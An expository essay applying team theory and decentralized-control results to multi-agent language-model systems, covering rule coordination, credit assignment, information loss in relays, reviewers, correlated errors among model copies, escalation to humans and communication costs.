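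These results roughly fit the theory. A persona makes agents different, as a label does, but being a quantum engineer doesn't determine whether an agent should guess high or low. Random variation helped somewhat, as it does with the two files. In preliminary runs with 7,150 groups, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50 percent.

The Qwen3 agents often reasoned in circles when the feedback seemed inconsistent with their own search, so Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once. Team theory doesn't cover this problem because it assumes that members reason without effort.

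### How hard the best rules are to find

In the format and file examples, the best rules are obvious because the components have no private observations. Private observations greatly increase the number of possible rules. Suppose each of two members has three actions and can receive any of 20 observations. A rule lists an action for every observation, so each member has 3²⁰ possible rules, or about 3.5 billion, and the team has about 10¹⁹ pairs of rules. One member's best reply to a partner whose rule is fixed is much easier to find, because the member can compare the three actions separately for each observation, which requires computing only 60 expected payoffs.

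The practical reason for improving rules one at a time is that the best joint rules can be hard to compute. Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that finding them is NP-hard for static teams. In *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied the problem of determining whether two agents can reach compatible decisions without communicating. A program can solve this problem in polynomial time if each agent has two options, but it is NP-complete once one agent has three. When an agent has only two options, ruling one out determines its choice, and a program can follow the consequences from case to case. Ruling out one of three options still leaves a choice, so the program may have to try a great many combinations.

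Finding the best combination of rules is harder still when a team acts repeatedly, because each rule must give an action for every history of observations. With two possible observations at each of ten steps, a member can have 1,024 histories by the last step. Bernstein and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that such problems are NEXP-hard with as few as two agents. This rules out a fast general method without assuming that P ≠ NP, an assumption that NP-hardness results need.

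Both results concern the worst case, so they leave room for particular teams to be easy, as Radner's are.

### A coordinator who knows only what everyone knows

In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012), Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis showed how to turn many team problems into a problem for one decision maker. They imagine a coordinator who has only the common information, meaning what all the members know. The right action may depend on a member's private information, so the coordinator cannot choose actions directly. It gives each member a prescription, which is a function from that member's private information to an action.

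The method works as follows:

1. From the common information, the coordinator works out the probabilities of each state of the world and of what each member privately knows.
2. It chooses the combination of prescriptions with the highest expected payoff, counting later steps as well as the present one.
3. The members apply their prescriptions to their private information and act.
4. Some of what happens becomes common information, and the coordinator revises its probabilities.

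Since the coordinator is a single decision maker who forgets nothing, it can find the best prescriptions by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step. Every member has the common information and can compute the same prescriptions for everyone, so the team doesn't need a real coordinator. *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019) therefore calls the coordinator "virtual".

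For example, suppose one of two workers must open a file, and each has the password with probability ½ but doesn't know whether the other has it. If both try at once, they block each other. At first, the prescriptions might be for worker 1 to try if it has the password and for worker 2 to wait. If nobody tries, worker 2 can conclude that worker 1 lacks the password, but only because it knows worker 1's prescription. The next prescription is then for worker 2 to try if it has the password.

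Hard problems can remain hard with this method because the coordinator chooses among whole functions from private observations to actions. If each member has 20 possible private observations and three actions, the coordinator must consider about 3.5 billion prescriptions for each member at each step. This number falls as members have less private information.

An orchestrator that writes instructions for workers resembles the coordinator. "Merge the change if the tests pass, otherwise report the failure" is a prescription, because the orchestrator doesn't yet know the test results. But an orchestrator has usually read material that the workers haven't, so the workers could not have worked out its instructions themselves.

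If each worker sees only its own instructions, it also can't draw conclusions from what the others do, the way worker 2 does in the password example. Sending every worker the full list of instructions would fix this, but the workers would have more text to read. A prescription also covers every possible observation, while an instruction in English covers only the cases that the orchestrator anticipated and leaves the worker's model to determine what to do in the others.

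### Tuning prompts separately or together

If a designer tunes each component's prompt while holding the others fixed, the score should stop rising once the rules are person-by-person optimal, which may be well below the best score the team could reach. The shortfall should be largest where components have to share a convention or divide a task. A component's rule should also lose value when its partners change, even if the new partners are individually better. A clean test of the first prediction would compare tuning the prompts one at a time with tuning them together, using the same starting prompts and the same number of trials. Recent work on training orchestrators and team strategies does not include that comparison, but some of its results bear on the predictions.

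In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) searched for strategies for a whole team. Each strategy set out shared instructions, roles for the members, and a series of discussion phases with chosen participants. Their mathematics team consisted of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. o3-mini read records of earlier attempts and proposed new strategies, and the whole team tried each one on a training problem. The search produced ten strategies from 15 training problems.

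On five mathematics and physics benchmarks, the team averaged 66.7 percent, against 48.8 percent for its strongest member. When o3-mini played every role, with about the same total computation, it averaged 58.7 percent. Choosing perfectly among the members' independent answers would have given 59.0 percent, so the discussions produced some correct answers that no member had found alone. A second team, which worked on knowledge and logic questions, had a much smaller advantage, scoring 72.8 percent against 72.1 percent for one model in all the roles.

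The search could change several prompts at once, so it could in principle escape a trap like the old format. Pappu and colleagues did not also tune the prompts separately, so their results do not show how much changing them together contributed.

Three copies of o3-mini averaged 56.0 percent with the mathematics strategies, almost 11 points below the original team, and the researchers attribute the gap to the variety of models in that team. But the strategies were also suited to its particular members. One strategy was to give agent 2 less weight if its derivations kept diverging, and another left agent 2 out of a checking phase. Agent 2 was originally DeepSeek, whose alternative derivations were sometimes useful and sometimes wrong. In the team of copies, the same instructions reduce the role of a member that is as good as the others. Strategies learned for three copies might have narrowed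 the gap.

Wu and Lu (2026), in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to plan work for six other models. The planner splits a task into subtasks and chooses how the workers should handle each one, for example alone, in a debate, or with a reviewer. A separate program picks the workers. The trained system averaged 51.5 percent on eight benchmarks, compared with 39.2 percent for the best single worker. The system averaged 38.3 percent with the same planner before training and 36.6 percent with a larger untrained planner. Training the planner to suit the rest of the system therefore helped more than using a larger one.

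Wu and Lu also replaced the workers with four that had not been used in training the planners. An earlier system, Conductor, learns to assign subtasks to particular workers. Its average fell from 44.0 to 40.9 percent, even though the best single worker in the new pool was slightly better than the old pool's. Wu and Lu's planner never learns which workers it has, and its average fell only from 51.5 to 50.2 percent. These results fit the second prediction.

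### Credit for a shared result

Team theory treats the expected payoff of every set of rules as known, but a training program has to estimate it from trial runs. These runs often give a score only for the final result, so the program must also determine which choices in a run to credit for that result.

Suppose a planner tries two ways of splitting a task, A and B, and two ways of organizing the workers for each. Split A succeeds with one organization and fails with the other, while split B fails with both. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the average score over the four combinations is ¼. A simple method credits every decision in a run with that run's score minus the average. The failed run with split A then counts ¼ against A, although A is the better split.

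Wu and Lu separate the two decisions by comparing organizations only under the same split and judging each split by its average over the organizations tried. In the example, split A gains ¼ from its average, and only the organization that failed under it loses credit. The table gives results for versions of the planner with the same underlying model, workers and number of training runs. Each row adds one change to the version above it.

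| Version of the planner | Average score | Worker calls |
|---|---|---|
| Both decisions in one pass, one shared score | 48.5 | 6.29 |
| Decisions in two stages | 49.2 | 7.33 |
| With information on how well the workers suit each subtask | 49.6 | 7.52 |
| With separate credit for each decision | 51.9 | 7.78 |
| With a penalty for worker calls | 51.5 | 5.35 |

Separate credit brought the largest gain. All the versions were trained to raise the whole system's score, but they differed in how well training could find good combinations of rules from a limited number of runs. The gain is therefore not evidence against choosing rules jointly.

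Judging a decision by its average result can keep a team from improving. In the format example, if a component's partner uses the new format less than a third of the time, the new format has a lower average result than the old one, so training will favour the old one. Wu and Lu's planner is less prone to this problem because it sees the split before it chooses an organization and can learn a suitable one for each split. They also describe LEMON, a system that assigns credit by editing individual fields of a plan. If two fields have to change together, editing either one alone would make the plan look worse.

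## What added stages, reviewers and copies contribute

Designers often try to improve a system by adding model calls, such as a further stage that refines the work, a reviewer that checks it, or several copies that answer and vote. In many cases the extra calls receive only material that the system already had. Team theory then implies a limit on what they can contribute, although real models often fall well short of that limit for other reasons.

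### The limit without new evidence

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) models a multi-agent system as a network of decision makers. Messages travel in one direction, so a system that loops is represented as a longer network with one node for each call. The nodes can use shared evidence, such as the user's request, and some also receive evidence from outside, such as a tool's output. Each node applies its rule to the information it has and sends a message onward, and the last node chooses the action. This model is from the paper's first version, published in March 2026. An October revision has the same title but a different model and new experiments.

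The basic theorem extends the imitation argument behind Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiment to any number of nodes. A network cannot have a lower expected loss than a single ideal decision maker who has all the evidence that enters it, for the following reasons:

1. Fix the rule of every node. If some nodes choose at random, let them draw their random numbers beforehand. These numbers have nothing to do with the right answer.
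2. The first node's message depends only on its evidence and its random numbers. The second node's message depends on its own evidence, its random numbers and the first message. Continuing in this way, the final action depends only on the evidence and the random numbers.
3. The single decision maker can draw random numbers in the same way, work out each message in turn and take the same final action. It then has exactly the network's expected loss.
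4. Imitating the network is only one of the rules open to the single decision maker, so its best rule does at least as well.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, reach the same limit through the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If *C* is the full context and agents derive their messages *M* from it, then *M* cannot contain more information about the answer than *C* does. They point out that this comparison assumes a single agent that uses its whole context perfectly. If a long context makes a model miss things, several agents may do better than one. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, likewise note that the central decision maker in Ao and colleagues' theorem has unlimited capacity, so the theorem does not rule out gains from splitting work among members with limited capacity.

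A stage that adds no new evidence cannot raise the best attainable result, but it can help a model that used the evidence poorly the first time.

### Garbling and Blackwell's ordering

A message is a garbling of some evidence if the process behind it adds nothing about the question. In symbols, the probability of message *m* may depend on the evidence *x*, but once *x* is fixed it does not depend on the answer *y*:

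*P*(*m* | *x*, *y*) = *P*(*m* | *x*)

A summary, a translation and a randomly chosen extract are all garblings. A message is not a garbling if its writer looks something up or adds a relevant fact that the evidence does not contain.

In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell proved that one source of information, *X*, is at least as good as another, *M*, for every decision if and only if *M* is a garbling of *X*. If *M* is a garbling of *X*, someone with *X* can produce *M* from it, and so can do at least as well as someone with *M*, whatever the possible actions, payoffs and prior probabilities. Otherwise, *M* is better for at least one decision.

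Arrow pointed out that some pairs of messages remain unranked. Suppose one summary of a test log gives the number of failed tests, and another names the first test that failed. Nobody can work out either summary from the other. The number is more useful for estimating how much work remains, and the name is more useful for starting the repair.

When all the nodes work from the same evidence, Ao and colleagues treat designing the network as choosing one garbling of that evidence within a communication budget. An ideal final decision maker would be indifferent to the number of planners, critics and summarizers, as long as it received the same information.

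### The cost of a noisy relay

Suppose a message reporting a yes-or-no fact, with both answers equally likely, passes along a chain in which each step has a 10 percent chance of reversing it. The probability that the message is right is 0.9 after one step. After two steps it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, where the second term is the chance that a second error cancels the first. After three steps it is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. After *n* steps it is ½ + ½ × 0.8ⁿ, which falls towards ½ as *n* grows.

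*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) contains a general form of this result. Each step multiplies the message's advantage over chance by the channel's reliability, which is 0.8 here. A chain can make up for this loss only if new evidence enters at later steps.

Ao and colleagues give a formula for the loss that communication causes. Let *π*(*X*) be the posterior, the probabilities that a decision maker should hold after seeing the evidence, and let *π*(*M*) be the posterior after seeing only the message. For scoring rules that reward honest probabilities, the rise in the best attainable expected loss is

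E[ *D*(*π*(*X*), *π*(*M*)) ]

where *D* measures how far apart the two posteriors are, and its form depends on the score. With the Brier score, which penalizes the squared error of a stated probability, *D* is the squared difference. With logarithmic loss, which penalizes giving a low probability to what turns out to be true, *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Its expected value then equals the conditional mutual information *I*(*Y*; *X* | *M*), which is the information about the answer *Y* that remains in the evidence for someone who has already read the message.

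In the yes-or-no chain, the evidence settles the question, so *π*(*X*) is 1 or 0. After one step, the reader should hold a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. The squared difference between that probability and *π*(*X*) is 0.01 when the message is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, and its average is 0.09.

| Steps | Message right | Mean squared difference | Information lost, of 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
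| 1 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 75.6% | 0.18 | 0.80 |

A distorted posterior does not always cause a wrong answer. If "yes" has a probability of 99 percent given the evidence and 70 percent given the message, an ideal reader answers "yes" in both cases. A multiple-choice test scores only the final choice, so a loss arises only when the message changes that choice.

### Relays on multiple-choice questions

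Ao and colleagues tested these ideas on 200 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-way multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The main model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. In the relays, the first stage received the question and wrote an analysis, and each later stage received only the previous stage's message. In other arrangements, the model had search tools.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
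|---|---|
| One agent | 90.7% |
| Relay of two stages | 41.2% |
| Relay of three stages | 43.5% |
| Relay of five stages | 22.5% |
| One agent with Wikipedia search | 87.2% |
| Two specialists with different search tools, and an aggregator | 89.8% |
| Two specialists with Wikipedia search, and an aggregator | 89.8% |

OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 89.9 percent alone to 37.0 percent in a three-stage relay.

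One further experiment varied the message passed between stages. On a subset of 50 questions, a three-stage relay that passed on a probability for each of the four options scored 75.2 percent, compared with 58.1 percent for the relay that passed on prose. Another experiment varied the evidence available to the model. On questions about 200 fictional entities, the model scored 24.3 percent alone and 82.7 percent with a tool that could look up the answers.

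The last result fits the theory well, because the tool supplied facts that the model could not have known. The search tools' failure to improve on 90.7 percent also fits well, if the model already knew most of what Wikipedia could add. Ao and colleagues also take the relay results as consistent with the theorem, since added stages without new evidence can only lose information, but that inference is much weaker.

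### Lost information and poor use of it

In the October revision, Ao and colleagues split a planner's error rate into the lowest rate attainable from the information it has received and the excess that comes from using that information imperfectly. This distinction is useful for checking the result because the theorem concerns the lowest attainable rate, whereas the relay scores measure the sum of both.

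Most of the fall happened at the first handoff, where accuracy dropped by about 50 points. Ao and colleagues gave the relay's first stage an unusual instruction, which was to describe what the question asked and which fields of knowledge were relevant, but not to answer. The next stage then had to choose a letter without having seen the question or the options. This severe garbling results more from that one instruction than from the number of stages. Moving from two stages to three made no clear difference.

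Even this channel could have preserved all the information, because the instruction forbade the first member to answer but not to quote. An ideal first member would have copied the question and its four options into the analysis. The relay therefore performed worse partly because its first member followed a poor rule, as the pairs in Sun and colleagues' puzzles did.

The five-stage score is even harder to explain by lost information alone. Random guessing on a four-way question is right 25 percent of the time, and random errors, as in the yes-or-no chain, pull accuracy down towards that level but not below it. A true accuracy below 25 percent would mean that the last stage did worse with its message than it would have by guessing, perhaps because the message was misleading or because the stage did not give a usable letter. With only 200 questions, however, a shortfall of 2.5 points could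 be sampling error.

Similarly, the score fell from 90.7 to 87.2 percent with Wikipedia search, although an ideal agent could have ignored the tool. This too suggests poor use of information, though not necessarily of the search results. The model may have reasoned less with the tool, because the single-agent prompt asked it to think step by step while the Wikipedia prompt asked only for the letter of the answer. A caption in the paper reports a gain of 3.8 points from the tool, which conflicts with the reported scores.

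The comparison between prose and probabilities has the same weakness. The first stage of the probability relay had to estimate how likely each option was, which amounts to answering the question, while the first stage of the prose relay was told not to answer it. The 17-point gap therefore reflects differences in both format and task. The probability relay also lost about 2.8 points per stage, although ideal members would have copied the four numbers without loss.

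As further evidence for their formula, Ao and colleagues compared the model's answer probabilities at the end of the relay with those of the single agent, question by question. The divergence between the two correlated with the fall in accuracy, at 0.72 for three stages and 0.44 for five. This correlation provides little independent support for the formula, because the model draws its answers from those same probabilities, and where the single agent is nearly always right, a large shift in them almost has to lower accuracy.

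Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, ran a cleaner test by calculating in advance the unavoidable penalty, in logarithmic loss, when a team's members share only their estimates of how likely an outcome is. Each of two agents saw a noisy sensor reading and one bit of a code. The bits were informative only in combination, so neither agent could convey its bit through such an estimate. Across nine settings, the actual penalty for Qwen3.5-27B differed from the calculated one by at most 0.020 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The theory predicted the size of the failure for this model, which came close to the ideal reader that the calculation assumes. A smaller Qwen model deviated more because it made errors in estimating probabilities and in reading the full evidence.

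Chu and Shen also show that probabilities can be a very bad message. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50 percent chance of a match whatever it has seen, so the two reports together reveal nothing. In a fuller version with 60 test cases, combining the agents' estimates gave 44 correct answers, while forwarding the specifications gave 60. This problem did not arise in Ao and colleagues' relay because its first stage had the whole question. A later stage needs only the posterior if no one has further evidence to combine with it.

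A model sometimes fails even when the message it receives contains all the information it needs. When Chu and Shen gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete table of 1,024 entries in a compact code, the model looked up the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. It succeeded in all 25 when it was allowed eight times as much reasoning on the same messages.

### Relays that keep their facts

A chain of language models can pass on information with little loss. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, gave a model a brief with twelve facts and had it restate the brief for the next call, six times in a row. The strong model preserved at least 97.3 percent of the facts in every message format. Most of the loss occurred when the first call put the brief into the message format, so errors did not accumulate as they do in the yes-or-no chain. Asking each call to analyse the brief before passing it on made the messages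 24 to 53 percent longer but had almost no effect on accuracy.

A weak model with 1.5 billion parameters preserved only 61 to 82 percent of the facts, depending on the format. Zeng also replaced a correct name with a false one halfway along the weak model's chains. The false name remained at the end of 83 to 100 percent of them, again depending on the format. Nothing else in the message implied the correct name, so an ideal member could not have restored it either.

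Zeng attributes collapses like the one in Ao and colleagues' relay to stages that transform what they receive instead of restating it. Long tasks often require such transformation because an agent has to condense a growing record. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studied this in 56 small interactive worlds with hidden rules. A single agent played each world eight times and kept its whole history. In a chain, eight agents each played once and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Each writer saw only the previous note and its own attempt. After eight attempts, the chains performed about as well as the single agent did after four.

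In one version of the chain, agents passed on the complete record and there was no loss, so changing agents did no harm in itself. In another, each agent received a 300-character note whose writer had read the complete record. This recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the worlds where it was largest, so most of the loss came from summarizing summaries.

The theory predicts the direction of this result, since a writer with the full record can produce any note that a writer with only the last summary could. It also explains why a later writer cannot recover the lost information. Finding a rule may require comparing several attempts, and the details of the early ones are gone. The notes had enough room for all the rules, which the designers of the worlds could state in 300 characters. With such a statement, even the weakest model nearly always succeeded.

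### Reviewers

A reviewer who rereads a draft and its sources has the same evidence as the author, so the review helps only if it corrects mistakes in how the author used that evidence, which an ideal author would not make. In an example from the October version of Ao and colleagues' paper, a service centre can handle eleven of twelve appointments itself and needs an outside provider for the other. A reviewer may notice that a schedule exceeds the centre's capacity by counting the appointments, but someone has to open the providers' records to find out which provider is available.

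Running a test can supply evidence, as opening a record can, because the result may depend on an installed library, a database or a file that the model has not seen. If the result follows entirely from code the model already has, the test adds no evidence, like the conflict report in Chacón Sartori's experiment. It still spares a real model a calculation it might get wrong.

Models that review their own answers gain little. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) includes a control in which models saw their own earlier answers to 500 mathematics questions and 500 knowledge questions. Each model's score stayed within five questions of its score alone. Reviewers abandoned right answers more often when they saw another model's wrong one. In 468 mathematics cases, only the reviewer had originally been right. Reviewers kept the right answer in 467 of these when shown their own answer,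 but in only 306 when shown the other model's. In the 493 equivalent knowledge cases, they kept it in 449 when shown their own answer and 218 when shown the other model's.

Some of these losses may come from sensible deference. A reviewer that trusts a stronger model will repeat some of that model's mistakes while avoiding some of its own. But an ideal reviewer that knew which model was stronger would adopt that model's answer unless departing from it was likely to help. In practice, the combination rarely did better than the stronger model alone.

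A reviewer can find many errors without improving accuracy. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) tested pipelines in which one call answered, another reviewed the answer, and the first then revised it. Self-review detected the largest share of errors, but it also rejected 35 percent of the correct answers and did not significantly improve accuracy. It produced one useful repair per 6.6 rejections, while a reviewer from another model family produced one per 2.3 and brought the only significant gain in accuracy. Self-review did little damage only because the revising model did not act on 83 percent of the mistaken rejections. If it had acted on all of them, accuracy would have fallen below that of a pipeline without a reviewer.

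Part of the advantage of using a different model fits the theory, because its weights contain other knowledge and its opinion may therefore not be a garbling of what the first model had. Another part is that a different model may not share the first model's mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the researchers allowed for how lenient each judge was and how persuasive each model's errors were. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds, across 12 models from four families, that the more similar two models' answers were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes.

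A second look by the same model can still help. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a model reviewed its finished text in a new session, without the record of how it had written it. This worked better than two rounds of review in the original session. The fresh reviewer had less evidence, so this result would be impossible for ideal reasoners, but it makes sense for a real model if its earlier reasoning keeps it from seeing a mistake.

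### When to ask a person

The networks in Ao and colleagues' model can also send a case to a human reviewer. The reviewer often has evidence that the system lacks, such as evidence about what the user wants, but the reviewer's time has a cost. The best rule is to send the case for review when the expected loss from the best immediate action is greater than the cost of the review plus the expected loss that would remain afterward.

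If the person is always right, the rule reduces to a threshold, which *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives. Let *p* be the probability that the system's answer is correct, *c* the cost of the person's time and *w* the cost of a wrong action. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*w*, and asking costs *c*, so the system should act on its own only if *p* is at least 1 − *c*/*w*. If a review costs $5 and a wrong action costs $50, the threshold is 90 percent. If the person would also be wrong in 4 percent of cases, asking has an expected cost of $7, and the threshold falls to 86 percent.

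The rule depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose a model is right in 80 percent of some class of cases, but its estimated probability of being right is 95 percent. It will act on all of them at an expected cost of $10 each, when a reliable person could have settled them for $5 each. The theory assumes that *p* is correct, so it gives the threshold but cannot predict this kind of overconfidence.

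### When shared errors help

Copies of a model often make the same mistakes. Whether this matters depends on how the task combines their work. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) illustrates this with two beliefs that are each wrong 20 percent of the time. Their errors may be independent, or both beliefs may be wrong in exactly the same cases.

| The task fails if | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
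|---|---|---|
| either belief is wrong | 36% | 20% |
| both beliefs are wrong | 4% | 20% |

A program that needs both a correct database query and a correct display fails if either is wrong. Fewer programs fail when the two mistakes tend to occur in the same program, because two mistakes in one program ruin only that program, while mistakes in two programs ruin both. When either of two reviewers can stop a change, a fault gets through only if both miss it. If each reviewer misses 20 percent of faults, adding a second reviewer with independent errors would reduce the rate of missed faults to 4 percent, but adding one who makes exactly the same errors would leave it at 20 percent.

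Beaumaster and Schrater prove a general version. Errors that tend to occur together give a higher expected payoff than independent errors of the same frequency if an additional error reduces the payoff less when others have already occurred, and a lower one if it reduces the payoff more. This resembles Crémer's result on common and separate readings, where the better arrangement also depended on how the members' actions interact.

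A test of this idea used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own and communicate through limited hints. Each player had one of two hidden conventions for interpreting hints, and the others had to infer which. Misreading a player can cost the team an important card, but any teammate who reads that player correctly may save it. Shared errors should therefore hurt the team when it has two or more lives. In tests with deliberately inserted errors, making all observers of a player share the same belief reduced the achievable benefit by 17 to 35 percentage points in all 16 settings.

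With only one life, a single misreading can end the game, which should make shared errors less harmful. Beaumaster and Schrater predicted a net gain from sharing in this case, but the two effects cancelled. The theorem gives a clear direction only when one kind of interaction dominates, and a designer may not know beforehand which one does.

### How many readers three copies are worth

Classical team theory assumes perfect reasoning, so a second copy with the same evidence adds nothing. A researcher can model reasoning errors by treating each copy as a noisy sensor, but then has to measure how the copies' errors are related.

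Beaumaster and Schrater had five language models read the opening rounds of 250 Hanabi games and infer the players' conventions. They took several separate samples from each model. If three copies are all wrong with probability *P* and one copy is wrong with probability *e*, the three are equivalent to ln *P* / ln *e* independent observers. This value is 3 if the copies' errors are fully independent and 1 if they are fully shared. The table covers only players who had received a hint, because the transcript contained no evidence about the rest.

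| Model | One copy wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Worth in independent observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |

The more accurate models gained much less from having three copies. Extra copies can catch only errors that vary from one sample to the next. If a model has a 10 percent chance of error on every case, all three copies fail in 0.1 percent of cases. If it is always right on 90 percent of cases and always wrong on the rest, all three fail in 10 percent, and adding more copies doesn't help. The stronger models had mostly stopped making errors that vary between samples. When one sample from Opus 5.5 misread a player who had received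 a hint, the other three samples did so too 78 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.4 mini.

At its highest effort setting, Opus 5.5 reasoned for longer, using 13 times as many tokens per answer, but its accuracy on these players did not change, and three copies were worth 1.10 observers. Mixing models helped somewhat. In teams of three drawn from four Claude models, the members were individually less accurate than Opus 5.5, but all three were wrong at the same time in only 7.5 percent of cases. Most of the remaining overlap in errors came from players who were hard for every model to read.

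Panels of models that judge other models' work have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges, and all nine were wrong at once on 5.1 percent of the items. By a standard formula, *k* judges with average correlation *ρ* are worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, which gives 2.18 for this panel and only about 2.5 for a hundred judges with the same correlation. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges are worth 3.51 independent ones, even when their verdict is unanimous. Judges from the same model family shared more errors on only one of two benchmarks, although the researchers expected this on both. Choosing models from different developers is therefore not a reliable way to obtain independent votes.

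People also share errors. Beaumaster and Schrater examined records of people labelling images, judging emotions in video clips and forecasting world events. Three people were all wrong 2.7 to 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Forecasters who had received the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. Members of the same forecasting team, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 15 percent more often than members of different teams. This suggests that sharing information made their errors more alike and sharing a method did not, though the forecasters may not have joined teams at random.

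Because errors can combine in such different ways, the accuracy of one copy is a poor guide to whether a team should rely on it. Beaumaster and Schrater propose a test based on the harm each wrong belief does alone, how much that harm grows or shrinks when two beliefs are wrong together, and how often that happens. The test requires a simulator in which researchers can insert wrong beliefs. They applied it to 57 combinations of language models and game settings, estimating the quantities on half of the data and checking the decisions on the other half. Across 20 random splits, a rule based on accuracy approved an average of 3.2 clearly harmful combinations, while their test approved none. Their test also rejected an average of 2.0 clearly beneficial combinations, compared with 5.0 for the accuracy rule.

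## What communication costs, and which messages repay it

A message is worth sending when it raises the team's expected payoff by more than it costs. The gain depends on what the reader already knows and how they will respond. Arrow proposes this comparison for his resource managers, who could send the centre more precise signals about their stocks at a higher cost. A designer can make the comparison for a whole channel before the system runs, and a member can make it for a single message after seeing what it has to report.

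### Tokens, delay and room

In a system of language models, a message takes tokens, time and room in the reader's context. The sender generates the tokens once, but the reader processes them on every call while the message stays in its context. Suppose a wrong answer costs $20, and a 1,000-token message lowers the chance of a wrong answer by half a percentage point. The message is worth 10 cents. If it stays in the reader's context for 40 calls at $5 per million tokens, processing it costs 20 cents, so the sender should shorten it or leave it out.

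Long conversations require models to process many tokens for the same reason. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) points out that if two models exchange *T* messages of *K* tokens each, the average message follows *K*(*T* − 1)/2 tokens of earlier conversation. With 50 messages of 200 tokens, that average is 4,900 tokens, so the models write 10,000 tokens in total and read 245,000.

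Delay depends on whether messages are sent one after another or at the same time, as well as on their number. Ten questions asked in sequence, with a 30-second wait for each answer, add five minutes. If ten workers each ask one question at the same time, the delay is only 30 seconds.

An ideal reader would lose nothing by receiving another message until its context was full. Once the context is full, adding a message means losing the value of whatever it displaces. A real model may overlook a fact in a long text even before then, and only an experiment can show how much this matters for a given model.

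When room is limited, a designer should compare messages by their gain per token. Suppose the reader has room for 1,000 tokens. A complete test log would fill it and raise the expected payoff by 6, while each of two summaries would take 500 tokens and, sent alone, raise it by 4. Sending both summaries is better if the second adds more than 2 once the reader has the first.

### Reporting only exceptions

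In the two-worker example with *k* = 1, telling worker 2 the value of *x*₁ lowers the expected loss from 1 to 5/6. The saving averages 1/6 but is much larger for some values of *x*₁ than for others. Without a message, both workers halve their requirements, and the expected loss for a given *x*₁ is *x*₁²/2 + ½. With a message, worker 1 chooses 2*x*₁/3, worker 2 adjusts to that choice, and the expected loss is *x*₁²/3 + ½. The message therefore saves *x*₁²/6.

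Suppose that each message costs 1/6. If worker 1 always reports, the cost of the messages cancels the whole saving. But worker 1 knows *x*₁, so it can report only when *x*₁²/6 exceeds 1/6, that is, when *x*₁ is above 1 or below −1. If *x*₁ has a normal distribution, worker 1 then sends a message 32 percent of the time, and these messages keep 80 percent of the saving. The table shows how the rule changes with the cost.

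| Cost of a message | Report *x*₁ if its size is above | Messages sent | Value kept | Net saving with this rule | Net saving from always reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/24 | 0.5 | 62% | 97% | 0.136 | 0.125 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 32% | 80% | 0.081 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 5% | 26% | 0.013 | −0.5 |

When no message arrives, worker 2 also learns that *x*₁ is not extreme. This makes no difference here, because high and low values are equally likely to go unreported, so worker 2 still expects *a*₁ to be 0 on average. If worker 1 reported only values above 1, silence would suggest that *x*₁ was somewhat low, and worker 2 should choose about 0.1 less than *x*₂/2.

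This inference depends on a reliable channel. If a message gets lost, worker 2 will treat an extreme case as an ordinary one. In an AI system, a worker that has crashed may look the same as one with nothing to report, so the scaffold needs a way to tell them apart.

Marschak and Radner studied arrangements of this kind, which they called reporting exceptions. Members handle ordinary cases themselves and pass on only the unusual ones. The early applications of team theory concerned similar choices about what to report. McGuire (1961), in *Some Team Models of a Sales Organization*, modelled a wholesale bakery whose drivers visit grocery stores every day, leave bread on consignment, and submit an order for the next day when they return to the plant. McGuire describes the organization entirely by how the drivers and the plant form these orders together. Reporting by exception in such a bakery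 would mean baking a standing order for each route and changing it only when a driver expected unusual demand.

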